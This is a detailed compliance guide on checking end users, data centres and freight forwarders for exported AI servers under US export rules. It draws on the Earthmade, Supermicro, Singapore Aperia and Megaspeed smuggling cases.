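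A customer can also answer that it will hold the goods in stock. BIS suggests then asking how likely it is to send them abroad or sell them within the country. This answer is normal from an electronics distributor, but a forwarder that gives it either has no end user yet or won't name one. Servers cost about $280,000 each, so very few companies buy them for stock before they have a customer.

A forwarder's promise to pass the rules on to the next buyer is hard to enforce, because the seller usually has no contract with that buyer. Asking for a copy of the next buyer's signed statement is better, and also shows whether the forwarder kept its promise.

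BIS advises sellers to tell customers from the start that US rules apply to the goods and which destinations need a licence. Forms drafted in 2025 probably list Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, as the guidance does, and so omit Singapore, Malaysia and the three other countries that BIS added in November 2026. A Malaysian customer could sign such a form honestly, then sell the servers to a company in Singapore without realising that the sale needs a licence.

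The guidance also has customers certify that they won't send the chips to restricted military-intelligence users or weapons programmes, but a smuggler will readily sign that. Companies that rent out computing power should attest that they don't provide it to train AI models for companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 destination. Similar concerns led to the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that denies wrongdoing and that the Commerce Department blacklisted in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026).

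### Questions for the forwarder

The Singapore forwarder that wanted 64 servers for its own warehouse might now say it is buying them for a cloud company in Johor. The seller can email the forwarder these questions to get the answers in writing.

| Question | Inadequate answer | Adequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who will operate the servers? | "Our client in Malaysia" | The company's registered name and number, and the engineer in charge |
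| Where will they run? | "Our warehouse first, site to be advised" | The data centre's street address, its operator and the date the space will be ready |
| Why isn't your client buying them itself? | "The client prefers it this way" | A reason backed by a document, such as a purchasing contract or credit agreement |
| Who owns the servers while you have them? | "We handle everything" | One named company, which matches the invoice and the insurance policy |
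| What do you earn on this sale? | "Normal commercial terms" | A fee or margin that appears in the contract |
| What happens if your client cancels? | "We have other buyers" | The servers stay where they are until the seller has approved a new statement |
| Who will sign for the end user? | "I can sign for them" | A manager whom the seller can reach at the company |

An honest salesperson who has never handled an order like this may give several of the inadequate answers at first, but should be able to get better ones from the client within a few days. The reply about other buyers should worry the seller most, because a forwarder that can quickly find another buyer for $18 million of AI servers is trading in them, even if it entered something else under "role".

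Forwarders may also have a legitimate reason to keep a client's name private: they fear the seller will bypass them and deal with the client directly. The seller can offer to sign a confidentiality agreement, promise not to compete for this order, and let the client send its statement directly to the seller's compliance staff. If the forwarder still refuses, that fear is no longer a good explanation. BIS says that unwillingness to attest to a request for information may be a red flag.

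### Testing the statement against other evidence

The most useful test is to phone the end user on a number the seller found without the forwarder's help. The company register, an old copy of the website or the data centre's reception may provide one. The caller should ask for the signatory by name and then let that person describe the order, including the number of servers, the model, the supplier and the delivery date. Reading out the statement and asking whether it is correct is much less useful, because someone who knows nothing about the order can still say yes.

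If the Johor company has never heard of the order, the seller can learn what it needs to know in a five-minute call. If the company confirms the order, that proves less, because a shell company can have its own telephone line and someone to answer it. The seller should therefore also call a business with no stake in the sale, such as the company's supposed landlord.

A quick check on the form is whether the phone code matches the company's address. Landlines in Johor begin with +60 7 and those in Kuala Lumpur with +60 3, while Singapore uses +65, Hong Kong +852 and mainland China +86. A Johor company that gives only a Hong Kong number should explain why. The reason may be innocent, since people keep their mobile numbers when they move. A matching code is only slightly reassuring, because anyone can rent an internet number with a Malaysian code.

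The seller should compare the user's address on the statement with the addresses of the forwarder's warehouse and the reseller's office, and look for the same unit number written in a different style. The installation address should match one that the data-centre operator publishes or confirms.

The contract between the forwarder and the end user is harder to fake. It should predate the order and state the quantity, the fee, who owns the goods, who insures them and where they will be delivered. If air freight costs $6 a kilogram, carrying the 10.9 tonnes of servers would cost about $65,000, plus the forwarder's charge for customs and handling. A fee of 5 per cent of the $18 million price would be $900,000, three times the annual profit assumed for this firm earlier. A forwarder paid that much is earning a dealer's margin, or a fee for lending its name. Some clients will want to black out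 the price, and the seller can accept that if the other terms remain visible.

The seller should make these checks before it takes any money. In the case of the 750 servers supposedly bound for Thailand, the chip maker did not try to verify the user until early February 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. By then, about four months had passed since Tommy Shad English signed an "Advanced Computing Certification", and the server maker had already taken his part payment.

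Before a compliance review in January, English asked the server maker to copy in two other people, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly. The server maker replied that Zheng's company was based in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was among the recipients. A seller can check any order the same way by looking at who receives the emails and who never replies.

English also signed an end-user certification for the second Thai order, which failed too. NVIDIA told CRN that the case showed its due diligence works well (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). It worked here because somebody tried to find the user instead of accepting the certificate. But the defendants had allegedly prepared for ordinary questions. When Kelly passed on a request for details of the company, its customers and its revenue, English replied, "I fake these weeks ago."

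### Earthmade Computer

The charges against Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, show that some compliance forms commit people to very little. The U.S. Department of Justice accuses him of using false papers to get more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026).

Townhall's *San Gabriel Valley Tech Executive Arrested on Charges of Smuggling $300 Million* (2026), which reproduces much of the official announcement, reports that Lui emailed an alleged conspirator in January 2024 to say that a Malaysian "transshipment company" wanted 70 servers. He attached an export compliance form indicating that the company knew US law restricted the servers' sale, transshipment or export. Later that month, according to the article, he placed the $7.6 million order for 27 servers.

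The form may have been accurate, since a company that moves controlled servers to China is likely to know about the restrictions. But knowing the law is different from promising to obey it, and the seller can't learn from either who will use the goods. The announcement doesn't show whether the manufacturer saw this form. Anyone who did should have asked why a transshipment company wanted 70 AI servers and who would own them.

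Other orders allegedly involved more elaborate documents. TecnoAndroid's *Chip Nvidia in Cina*, an Italian account of the indictment, reports that Lui presented documents for a fictitious buyer headed by a "Jackie Lui" to obtain 100 H100 servers worth more than €19 million. According to the FBI, he had bought a real person's identity documents three years earlier for use in such deals. If so, a passport copy attached to the end-user statement would not have revealed that the buyer was fictitious, but a video call with the supposed buyer might have. TecnoAndroid also describes 92 servers that allegedly went from Singapore to Malaysia, then to Hong Kong and finally to a company in Hangzhou.

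The Justice Department's announcement dates the scheme to 2023 and 2024, but NDTV Profit reports that, according to the charging papers, the conspiracy continued until at least mid-August 2026. If the longer period is right, Lui was still taking part in the scheme more than a year after BIS published its advice on end-user statements.

Lui pleaded not guilty to all three counts on 5 October, according to the Chinese-language World Journal's *涉走私逾3億元AI產品去中國 華男不認罪 家屬痛哭*. The judge agreed to release him on bail secured by his three properties, worth about $1.5 million, and barred him from leaving the country or opening new bank accounts. He faces up to 20 years in prison on each conspiracy count and 10 for smuggling. World Journal also reports that he founded Earthmade in 2021, the year his hotpot restaurant closed, so a check for companies incorporated after the October 2022 controls would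 not have flagged it.

### The Singapore prosecution

Singapore's case is about the end-user statements themselves. Police and customs officers arrested nine people in raids in February 2025 after an anonymous tip-off. On 27 February, prosecutors charged three of them with defrauding the suppliers by false representation.

| Date | Accused | Main allegations |
|---|---|---|
| February and March 2025 | Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie | Conspiring to defraud Dell and Supermicro; the original charge involved about US$250 million |
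| February 2025 | Li Ming | False statements to Supermicro, involving about US$140 million |
| April 2026 | Jenny Lim | Conspiring with Wei and Woon to mislead Dell about the end user |
| July 2026 | The same four people, three Aperia Group companies and Luxuriate Your Life | Further fraud charges, which add Asus as a supplier; money laundering (Wei, Woon and Lim); fraudulent trading (Li) |
| November 2026 | Shi Bingzhe, Superphi and NJ Global Financial | Acquiring the proceeds of the alleged fraud |

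The sums come from CNA's *S$55 million Good Class Bungalow seized in connection with Nvidia chip movement* (2026). Wei, Woon and Lim were senior officers of the Aperia Group, whose companies include Aperia International and Aperia Cloud Services. Between November 2023 and February 2025, they allegedly told the suppliers that one of the group's companies would be the end user. CNA's earlier report, *2 men charged with fraud over alleged movement of Nvidia chips*, adds that Wei and Woon are accused of promising in 2024 not to transfer the servers to anyone but the "authorised ultimate consignee of end users". That wording is hard to follow, and a supplier given such a promise should insist on a company's name instead.

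The police say Li controlled Luxuriate Your Life. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* reports that he allegedly told Supermicro that he was an employee and that the company would hold the servers and lease them to other companies. Even if the leasing claim had been true, it would not have identified any of the companies that were going to use the servers, so the next step would be to ask who they were.

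The November charges suggest where some of Aperia's servers went. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that Superphi and NJ Global Financial acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. That is about one transaction a week, averaging 22 servers each. A real end user would not sell servers at that rate, and a supplier receiving a repeat order could have asked where the previous servers were. NJ Global Financial faces 35 of the 41 charges against the two companies. If its name describes its business, listing it honestly as the next customer would have raised BIS's red flag about financial institutions.

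The 917 servers were worth more than US$100 million in total, an average of at least $109,000 each. If the total was close to $100 million, the average was less than half of what Earthmade paid for each of its H100 servers, so the 917 may include less powerful machines. The authorities say the servers may have contained NVIDIA chips but don't claim that all of them did.

Singapore companies received the servers and then sent them to Malaysia, but the fraud charges don't depend on where the servers went next. According to Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026), Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it does act against fraud. A false statement about the end user can therefore be a crime in Singapore even if nobody proves that the servers reached China.

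The case has not reached a verdict. The first four defendants had not entered pleas at the start of July, according to The Standard's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud*. Wei faces 11 charges, and his lawyers told The Straits Times that he and the Aperia companies would contest all of them. They asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account, and the US rules changed during the period. That may help against a charge based on an unclear rule, but it less clearly answers the accusation that a company said it would use servers and then sold them. The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore* dates Shi's charges to 12 November. He and his two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

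### What a signature changes

Without a statement about the end user, Singapore's prosecutors would have had much less to charge. A signed statement shows who made the claim and when, and makes it harder for that person to say later that there was a misunderstanding. In the Thai case, Zheng allegedly texted that the group was only talking and that "no one can hold it as evidence[] against us". By then English had signed a certification, which prosecutors later included in the complaint.

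A detailed end-user statement and a record of checks also help the seller, because they give it a much stronger claim to have been deceived than if it had asked nothing. Dell, Supermicro and Asus were allegedly deceived in the Singapore case. But the customer's signature shifts only part of the liability. Under the EAR, a seller that is aware of a high probability of diversion has knowledge of it, even if the customer signed a denial. An incomplete form can leave the seller worse off, because if it ships with the installation address blank, its own file shows that it knew the address was missing.

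Even a checked end-user statement does not establish who will use the servers. The signatory may be lying or may have believed a client's lie, and an honest user can sell the machines a month after they arrive. The seller's employees may also know that the statement is false. The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud* reports that in March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with Supermicro, including its co-founder, with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of AI technology to China. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty. Whatever the outcome, someone other than the salesperson who earns a commission on the order should call the end user.

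## Checking that the servers are installed and stay in place

A seller can confirm by phone that a company in Johor expects forty servers, but still not know whether the company has anywhere to run them or whether the servers will be there next year. The evidence for both is at the site, and the most useful evidence comes from people other than the buyer.

### The data centre's written confirmation

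Many companies that own AI servers rent space, power and cooling for them from a data-centre operator, an arrangement known as colocation. The operator knows which customers have contracts, how much power each may draw and who may enter the halls, and it usually has no stake in the sale of the servers.

In its guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advises sellers to ask the data centre to attest in writing that the end user is authorised to operate there and that the site has the infrastructure for the type of server ordered. Red flag 10 in the guidance applies if the data centre does not or cannot affirm that it has the power, cooling or space.

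A truthful attestation on those two points can still be almost useless. An operator with room for only one eight-chip server can truthfully confirm that it can run that type of server, and a customer that rents one rack for its email is authorised to operate at the site. The seller should ask the operator to add the number of servers, the customer's contracted power, the hall and racks the servers will occupy, and the date the space will be ready. Forty of NVIDIA's DGX B300 servers call for at least 580 kilowatts of contracted power, so if the attestation lists only 60, the servers are going somewhere else.

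Operators often refuse, reasonably, to discuss their customers with strangers. The end user can sign a short release allowing them to answer the seller. The seller should then write to the operator at an address it found independently and have the reply sent directly to the seller's compliance staff.

If the end user owns the building, the attestation is just another statement by the buyer, so the seller needs documents from outsiders, such as the electricity company's connection agreement or the contract for the cooling plant. For a large site, recent satellite images will show whether there is a finished building with cooling equipment around it.

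### How many servers ten megawatts will run

BIS also advises sellers to find out whether a data centre can run more than 10 megawatts of these servers. It recommends extra scrutiny of sites at or above that threshold, because they may be able to give companies headquartered in countries of concern enough computing power to train AI models. The guidance doesn't convert the threshold into a number of servers, so the table does this for two of NVIDIA's eight-chip machines, using their maximum power.

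| | DGX H100 | DGX B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum power of one server | 10.2 kW | 14.5 kW |
| Servers, if the 10 MW is for servers alone | About 980 | About 690 |
| Chips in those servers | About 7,840 | About 5,520 |
| Servers, if the 10 MW must also cover cooling and losses of 40 per cent | About 700 | About 490 |

BIS's wording fits the servers-alone reading better, which puts the threshold somewhere between 700 and 1,000 servers. An order for forty is far below that, but the threshold applies to the site. If the forty are going into a 20-megawatt data centre, the seller should find out who uses the rest of the site.

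The November 2026 rule has a much lower threshold of more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP) provided to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 destination. About 750 H100 chips reach that threshold. They fit in 94 servers, which draw slightly less than one megawatt. A 10-megawatt site full of H100 servers has roughly 125 million TPP, so it would exceed the threshold by renting a tenth of its capacity to Chinese companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low and notes that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence, as a low-volume order.

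### The data centre's own customers

Until November, a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy advanced chips could apparently still rent time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres grew up in neighbouring countries to meet that demand, and suggests there was little reason to smuggle chips when renting them seemed to be legal. An inspector could visit such a site, find every server in its rack and not know that a company in Shenzhen was using all of them.

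The new section 744.24 of the EAR deals with this by making the seller look at the data centre's customers. A seller needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the servers are destined for a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than the threshold amount. According to Holland & Knight, Note 3 to the section requires the seller to "obtain and be able to provide sufficient information" about how the data centre checks its customers. The information must cover any ownership or control of those customers from China, Macau or another D:5 destination, and the seller must keep records of it.

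The seller has to ask whether the data centre checks what its larger customers do for their own clients, because a list of customers' names won't be enough. Holland & Knight reports that BIS also counts computing power rented to an unrestricted customer that is training models for a Chinese company. If a Japanese software firm rents 100 servers in Johor to build a model for a client in Hangzhou, the servers may count towards the threshold even though the data centre has no Chinese customer.

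It should also ask about other sites. The rule counts "linked data centers" together, meaning separate facilities that share resources and workloads as one system. If Chinese companies rent all of two linked halls with 50 H100 servers each, the combined total exceeds the threshold even though neither hall does alone. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves these customers from the rest, which would also make the operators' answers easier to check.

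Law firms disagree about what happens when a data centre can't or won't provide this information. The National Law Review article on the rule treats the refusal as a red flag that the seller has to resolve before proceeding. Holland & Knight and WilmerHale read the rule as presuming that the seller has knowledge of the prohibited use, as does Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

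The two readings lead to the same result if the seller learns nothing more, since shipping with an unresolved red flag can itself lead to a finding of knowledge. They differ when the seller has other evidence. Suppose a data centre in Osaka refuses to share its customer checks, citing privacy law, but its published accounts show that a Japanese bank rents the whole site. On the first reading, the accounts might resolve the red flag. On the second, the seller is presumed to have knowledge and must either rebut that presumption, if the rule allows it, or apply for a licence.

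In its summary at the start of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) demands "robust due diligence" from exporters and data centres, which is consistent with either reading. The presumption is probably the better reading, because three of the four firms adopt it and Holland & Knight's account closely follows the language of Note 3. A seller facing a refusal should have its lawyers read Note 3 and BIS's published FAQs, because a law firm's summary will not be much of a defence.

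The control also applies after delivery. If a data centre starts renting restricted amounts of computing power to Chinese companies a year later, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, even though the servers haven't moved, and the owner or operator must apply for a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, the original seller's knowledge is assessed as of the time of the sale. The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains that sellers shipping without a licence must, in specified circumstances, notify the recipient that such a change needs BIS's authorisation. The notice should go to the company that will run the servers as well as to the reseller, who may never pass it on.

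Data centres that already provided significant computing power to these companies before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence to continue. The rule excludes systems that only recommend products or content, as online shops and social networks do, provided somebody reports the arrangement to BIS. A seller should ask for a copy of that report, because a customer could easily make a false claim that a system only makes recommendations.

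WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of this. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside the EAR, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill Congress has not passed, which would have given it power over such services. Its authority is most doubtful for services from machines already abroad. Shipping a server is an export under any interpretation, so a seller would take a large risk by ignoring the customer checks in the hope that a court would strike down the rule.

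Banks have started asking similar questions. The Insider's *Крупные банки начали проверять дата-центры в Юго-Восточной Азии*, which relays a Bloomberg report, names Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's three largest banks among those asking data-centre clients to say who uses their chips and to prove that they comply. Lenders froze work on a $480 million loan to buy NVIDIA chips for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. A seller can ask an end user for the answers it gave its bank, since people are more careful about what they tell a lender that can call in a loan. Any difference between those answers and the ones the seller received is worth following up.

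### Site visits and serial numbers

BIS describes visits to the data centre as a best practice and accepts independent certified auditors as an alternative. Its guidance doesn't mention serial numbers or a second visit. A seller needs both, because a single visit without a list of serial numbers shows only that the site had some servers that day.

The first visit should take place before the sale, mainly to check the building. The visitor can see whether the hall exists, read the rating of the electrical equipment and ask the site manager when the cooling will be ready. An empty hall with the right power supply is a good sign. If the hall is already full, it is unclear where another forty servers will fit.

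Before shipping, the manufacturer records the serial number of every server and of the valuable parts inside it. It lists the parts because the boards that hold the chips can be shipped without the rest of the server, as they were in Operation Gatekeeper. After installation, the end user returns the list with a rack position beside each number. The list is also useful later if someone in another country asks for a repair or offers one of the servers for sale.

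On the second visit, the inspector should test the list by checking a selection of the machines on it. The inspector, not anyone at the site, should choose the machines that day. Each one should be running, so that the inspector can read its serial numbers through the server's own management software and have it run a short calculation that only a machine with these chips could finish in the time allowed. These checks take a few minutes per server and need an engineer rather than a sales manager.

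Electricity use is a useful check on the whole group of servers. Forty DGX B300 servers running at 60 per cent of their maximum power use about 250 megawatt-hours a month. The operator usually meters its customers' power for billing, and if the bills show a tenth of that amount, most of the servers are either switched off or absent. A new cloud company may legitimately have idle machines while it looks for customers, but even idle servers draw a noticeable amount of power.

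All of this has to be in the sales contract, because after delivery the customer has no other reason to let an inspector in. The contract should give the seller access at short notice for several years and require the customer to get the seller's approval before moving the servers.

Follow-up visits are a slow way to discover that servers are missing. If the seller visits every twelve months and the servers leave at a random time between visits, they will have been gone for six months on average before anybody notices. Visiting every three months cuts that to about six weeks but costs four times as much. Neither schedule gets the servers back, so inspections are most useful when the customer keeps buying, because the seller can then refuse the next order.

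### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected to Supermicro over the alleged smuggling of servers to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom the indictment calls a broker and "fixer". Supermicro is not a defendant, and the indictment doesn't name the manufacturer, but Reuters reported that it is widely believed to be Supermicro.

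According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that servers it ordered went on to China in unmarked boxes. At least $510 million worth allegedly went between late April and mid-May 2025. A seller visiting every three months could easily have missed these shipments. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* places the buyer in Thailand and reports that servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

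The manufacturer could have checked whether the buyer had a site large enough for its purchases. At about $281,000 per server, the price in the Earthmade order, $2.5 billion buys about 8,900 servers, which need about 90 megawatts. Many of the servers were probably newer and more expensive, but even at twice the price and half the number, they would have needed more than 45 megawatts, several times the level at which BIS wants extra scrutiny. Very few companies in the region have a site that large, and it would be hard to hide.

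UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* reports that the defendants and others allegedly tried to evade checks by Supermicro's auditors and the US government. Prosecutors say that thousands of non-working units stood in for the real servers. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* adds that in December 2025 a Commerce Department officer inspected what were supposedly the servers in storage, but according to the indictment the real ones had already gone to China.

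If the allegations are true, the inspections failed to establish that the units on show were the ones the manufacturer had sold, or that they worked. Counting units can't establish either. One count in August 2025 came to 2,107 units. If those were everything the company bought for its $2.5 billion, each would have cost almost $1.2 million, about four times the Earthmade price, so the count probably covered only part of the purchases even if every unit was genuine.

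AI servers that stay in a warehouse for months should worry an inspector, even if every box is full. AI chips lose value as newer ones come out, so a company that has spent heavily on them has a strong reason to switch them on. If its data centre is late, the builder and the electricity company can confirm the delay and give a new date. If there is no such date, the seller has a reason to stop selling to that customer.

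The case also raises the problem of who runs the checks at the supplier. An auditor relies on colleagues for the list of what was sold and an introduction to the customer, but in this case prosecutors accuse a board member and a sales manager. The auditor should take the list from the factory's records, arrange the visit directly with the site and report to directors who have no part in sales. Supermicro said in August 2026, after an independent review, that its current senior management had not known of the alleged scheme.

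Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, covering export-control violations, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstruction of justice. The hearing was on a Thursday, apparently the 8th, but reports differ on the date because the court filing that revealed the plea emerged a day later. The court is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027. His plea doesn't prove the charges against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty, or Chang, who remains a fugitive. The court had set Liaw's trial for 2 November 2026, but whether it began then is unconfirmed.

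### Taiwan and Megaspeed

In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted employees of the supplier and others over 130 servers, 74 of which allegedly went to China. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan indicted nine people over the smuggling of NVIDIA B300 chips, apparently in the same case.

When this large a share of the servers is missing, a small random check will nearly always reveal it. Suppose all 130 were meant for one site and 56 are still there. If an inspector picks five of the 130 serial numbers at random and asks to see those machines, the chance that all five are there is (56 × 55 × 54 × 53 × 52) ÷ (130 × 129 × 128 × 127 × 126), or about 1.3 per cent.

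Detecting a smaller loss requires checking more machines. If only 13 of the 130 are missing, a check of five machines will miss the problem 59% of the time, and a check of twenty will miss it about 10% of the time. For an order of forty, the inspector may as well check every machine. These odds hold only if the inspector is honest and has an accurate list, and either condition can fail if one of the supplier's employees is part of the scheme.

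Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, shows that a physical check may settle little about a business that rents out its machines. The company was inspected in June 2025. That October, NVIDIA said it had visited several Megaspeed sites itself and found no reason to suspect diversion. The Commerce Department blacklisted the company in November 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The blacklisting doesn't prove that the inspectors were wrong, because the servers they saw may have been where they should have been. The Korea Times has reported that firms linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former head, listed $270 million of AI servers in China. An inspector visiting a data centre in Southeast Asia would not see what other companies own elsewhere, or who was logging in to the servers. To check this at a cloud company, the inspector would have to compare the machines with the customer contracts and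 the records of which accounts used them, which is close to what the November rule now requires.

### Independent auditors

An outside auditor has advantages over the seller's own staff. It earns no commission on the next order, and if it has an office in Malaysia, it can reach Johor in a few hours without giving a week's notice. If several manufacturers use the same auditor, it can also notice when two of them have been shown the same rack.

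BIS asks for "certified" auditors without naming a certificate, and the common certificates don't cover this work. ISO 27001, which many data centres hold, covers information security management, and the Uptime Institute's tier ratings cover how well a site copes with failures. A data centre can hold both even if the servers in question are in Shenzhen. The seller therefore has to write the auditor's instructions itself and ask for serial numbers, evidence that the machines are running, power records and customer contracts.

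The usual weakness of an audit is who pays for it. An auditor hired by the data centre or by the seller's sales department may lose that client after a bad report. The seller's compliance staff should choose the auditor, pay for the work and change firms every few years. Forty servers at the Earthmade price cost about $11.2 million, so if a visit costs $20,000, four visits would add less than 1 per cent to the bill. That is affordable for an order of this size but hard to justify for one or two servers.

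An auditor can demand documents that a visiting salesperson would be too polite to ask for, but has no power to search a building or question people under oath. The Commerce Department's officer in the Supermicro case had much more authority and still allegedly heard false statements. Auditors will probably catch careless diverters and make careful ones spend more, but they are least effective when someone at the supplier is helping the diverters.

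### Chips that can prove where they are

Location verification would replace some of these visits with a test over the network. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back the signature. The signature identifies the chip, and the time it takes to arrive limits how far away the chip can be.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a computer's message within t milliseconds must be within about 100 × t kilometres of that computer. If a computer in Singapore gets a reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is no more than about 400 kilometres away, a range that also includes Johor and Kuala Lumpur. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply, however good the connection.

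A slow reply proves much less, because networks are often congested and cables rarely run straight. A chip in Johor might take 30 milliseconds to reply when the network is congested. The test therefore has to run many times, and the seller should look at the fastest replies. The test also needs a trusted computer reasonably close to each site.

A chip that is switched off doesn't respond, so a single failed test of one server is inconclusive. But a lack of response from a couple of thousand servers for several months is informative, and in a case like Supermicro's, noticing it would have cost far less than an inspection. The method can't show who is using the chip, so it doesn't address use by remote customers. It also depends on the key staying secret and on older chips accepting new software.

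Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of the House introduced a companion bill. The act would require location verification for controlled chips within 180 days of becoming law, and would require exporters to tell BIS when they learn that chips have been diverted. The bill's current status is unconfirmed. If it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it would have to be reintroduced.

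In August 2025 NVIDIA argued publicly that its chips should have no "kill switches" or back doors, because hackers and hostile governments could use them too. This is a serious objection to a switch that turns a chip off remotely, but a weaker one to a test that only measures a delay. In December 2025 NVIDIA itself announced optional software that lets data-centre operators monitor their chips, including their location.

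A smuggler will not install the software if it is optional. Without waiting for Congress, a seller can make installing it a condition of the sale and require the customer to share the results. A company that intends to run forty servers in Johor gives up very little by agreeing. A bank or a government department may have good security reasons to refuse, but should then accept more visits.

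## What freight forwarders must check themselves

Location software can show that a server has left Johor only after it has gone. A forwarder often hears about the move beforehand, because somebody has to book the lorry and the flight.

### What a forwarder can see

Suppose the forty servers for Johor land at Kuala Lumpur, and that afternoon the forwarder's local office gets an email asking it to hold the crates at the airport and quote a price for flying 8.3 tonnes to Hong Kong on Friday. The server maker is unlikely to hear about this unless the forwarder tells it. The forwarder may also get requests to change the delivery address, put a new name on the waybill, split the load or move the goods into plain boxes. Because it has the original instructions, it can ask why they have changed. Any of these requests can have an innocent reason, such as a damaged crate or a closed loading bay.

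A careful smuggler will use one forwarder to deliver the crates to a warehouse and another to take them onward. The first forwarder then has a signed delivery note, and the second has no record of the crates' earlier shipment.

A forwarder knows little about what is inside a sealed crate. Airport screening is meant to detect explosives and doesn't distinguish one graphics processor from another. Opening the crate might reveal a model number, but smugglers can cover labels, as they did in the Operation Gatekeeper case. Warehouse staff can't be expected to take a server apart to identify its chips.

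The forwarder can still compare the shipping documents with the crates. AI servers weigh several times as much as most ordinary servers. If the invoice lists "computer parts" worth $50,000, but the customer wants forty 200-kilogram crates insured for $11 million, the forwarder should ask the customer to explain the discrepancy.

### Duties in ordinary and routed exports

Under BIS's current advice, *Freight forwarder guidance and best practices* (28 March 2024), forwarders must comply with the EAR even when they rely on information from their customers. A forwarder that files the export data needs written authority to do so. It must ask for any missing classification or licence details, resolve differences between the invoice and its instructions, and check the data before and after filing. If the exporter files its own data, the forwarder supplies the transport details and obtains the filing's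 confirmation number or an exemption code. BIS also recommends that forwarders screen all known parties against the US lists, whoever files.

If a sale is licensed, the forwarder must make sure that the shipment matches the licence. The November 2026 rule extended this duty to most shipments to Malaysia and Singapore. A forwarder given a new delivery address can now compare it with the licence.

Other duties depend on who appoints the forwarder. In a routed export, the foreign buyer does.

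| | Ordinary export | Routed export |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorises the filing | The US seller | The foreign buyer |
| Who files the export data | The seller or its forwarder | The buyer's US agent, usually a forwarder but sometimes the seller |
| Who decides whether a licence is needed and applies for it | The seller | The seller, unless the buyer accepts this responsibility in writing; then the buyer's US agent |
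| Who answers for errors in the filing | The seller and its forwarder | The buyer and its agent; the seller for the information it supplied |

Unless the buyer accepts responsibility for the licence in writing, the seller remains the exporter under the EAR and must apply for it, even if the seller assumed the buyer's forwarder would. If the buyer does accept responsibility in writing, the buyer's US agent must apply instead. A forwarder acting as that agent for forty AI servers has to find out who owns the consignee and who rents computing power from the data centre, which is far from its usual work.

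Under BIS's *Freight forwarder guidance*, an older version of the advice, a seller that hands over the licence decision must still supply the classification, or the technical details needed to work it out, if the buyer or its agent asks. It must also pass on anything it knows that will affect the decision, such as a parent company in Shenzhen.

The older guidance also states that hiring an agent "does not relieve a party of its compliance responsibilities". A forwarder that relies in good faith on what the seller told it has some protection, but BIS warns against careless use of "No License Required". Shipping through a forwarder does not protect a seller that knows where the goods are going. DLA Piper (2025) describes BIS's settlement with Eleview, a Virginia exporter that sent goods to a Finnish forwarder that passed them to the Russian postal system. In other filings, Eleview named a Turkish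 company as ultimate consignee, although it knew the equipment was for a Russian telecommunications company.

### Warning signs on each side

BIS gives forwarders their own list of red flags. One is an ultimate consignee whose business doesn't normally use the goods, which is also the concern when a forwarder is named as the recipient. Others are an exporter that can't answer questions about its customer or the destination, and one that doesn't provide the goods' classification when asked. A forwarder should also question a routed shipment if a company in a third country arranges or pays for it and has no apparent connection to the sale, such as a Hong Kong trading firm paying the freight on servers from Los Angeles to Johor.

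Sellers have a separate list of warning signs for judging forwarders, such as not asking for the classification, filing without written authority or refusing to supply a copy of the filing. The most alarming sign is a forwarder routinely using the seller's details for filings the seller never authorised, because somebody may be exporting other goods in the seller's name. The seller can check for this in its government export records. The Census Bureau supplies twelve months of data free each year on written request.

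A forwarder that finds a red flag has to ask about it and refuse the shipment if the answers don't resolve it. BIS's *Best Practices for Preventing Unlawful Diversion of U.S. Dual-Use Items* (2011) includes a complaint that risky buyers try several divisions of a forwarding company, or several companies, until one takes the job with few questions. BIS advised forwarders to tell all their branches when they refuse a shipment. That doesn't warn competitors, so the forwarder should also report a serious case to BIS.

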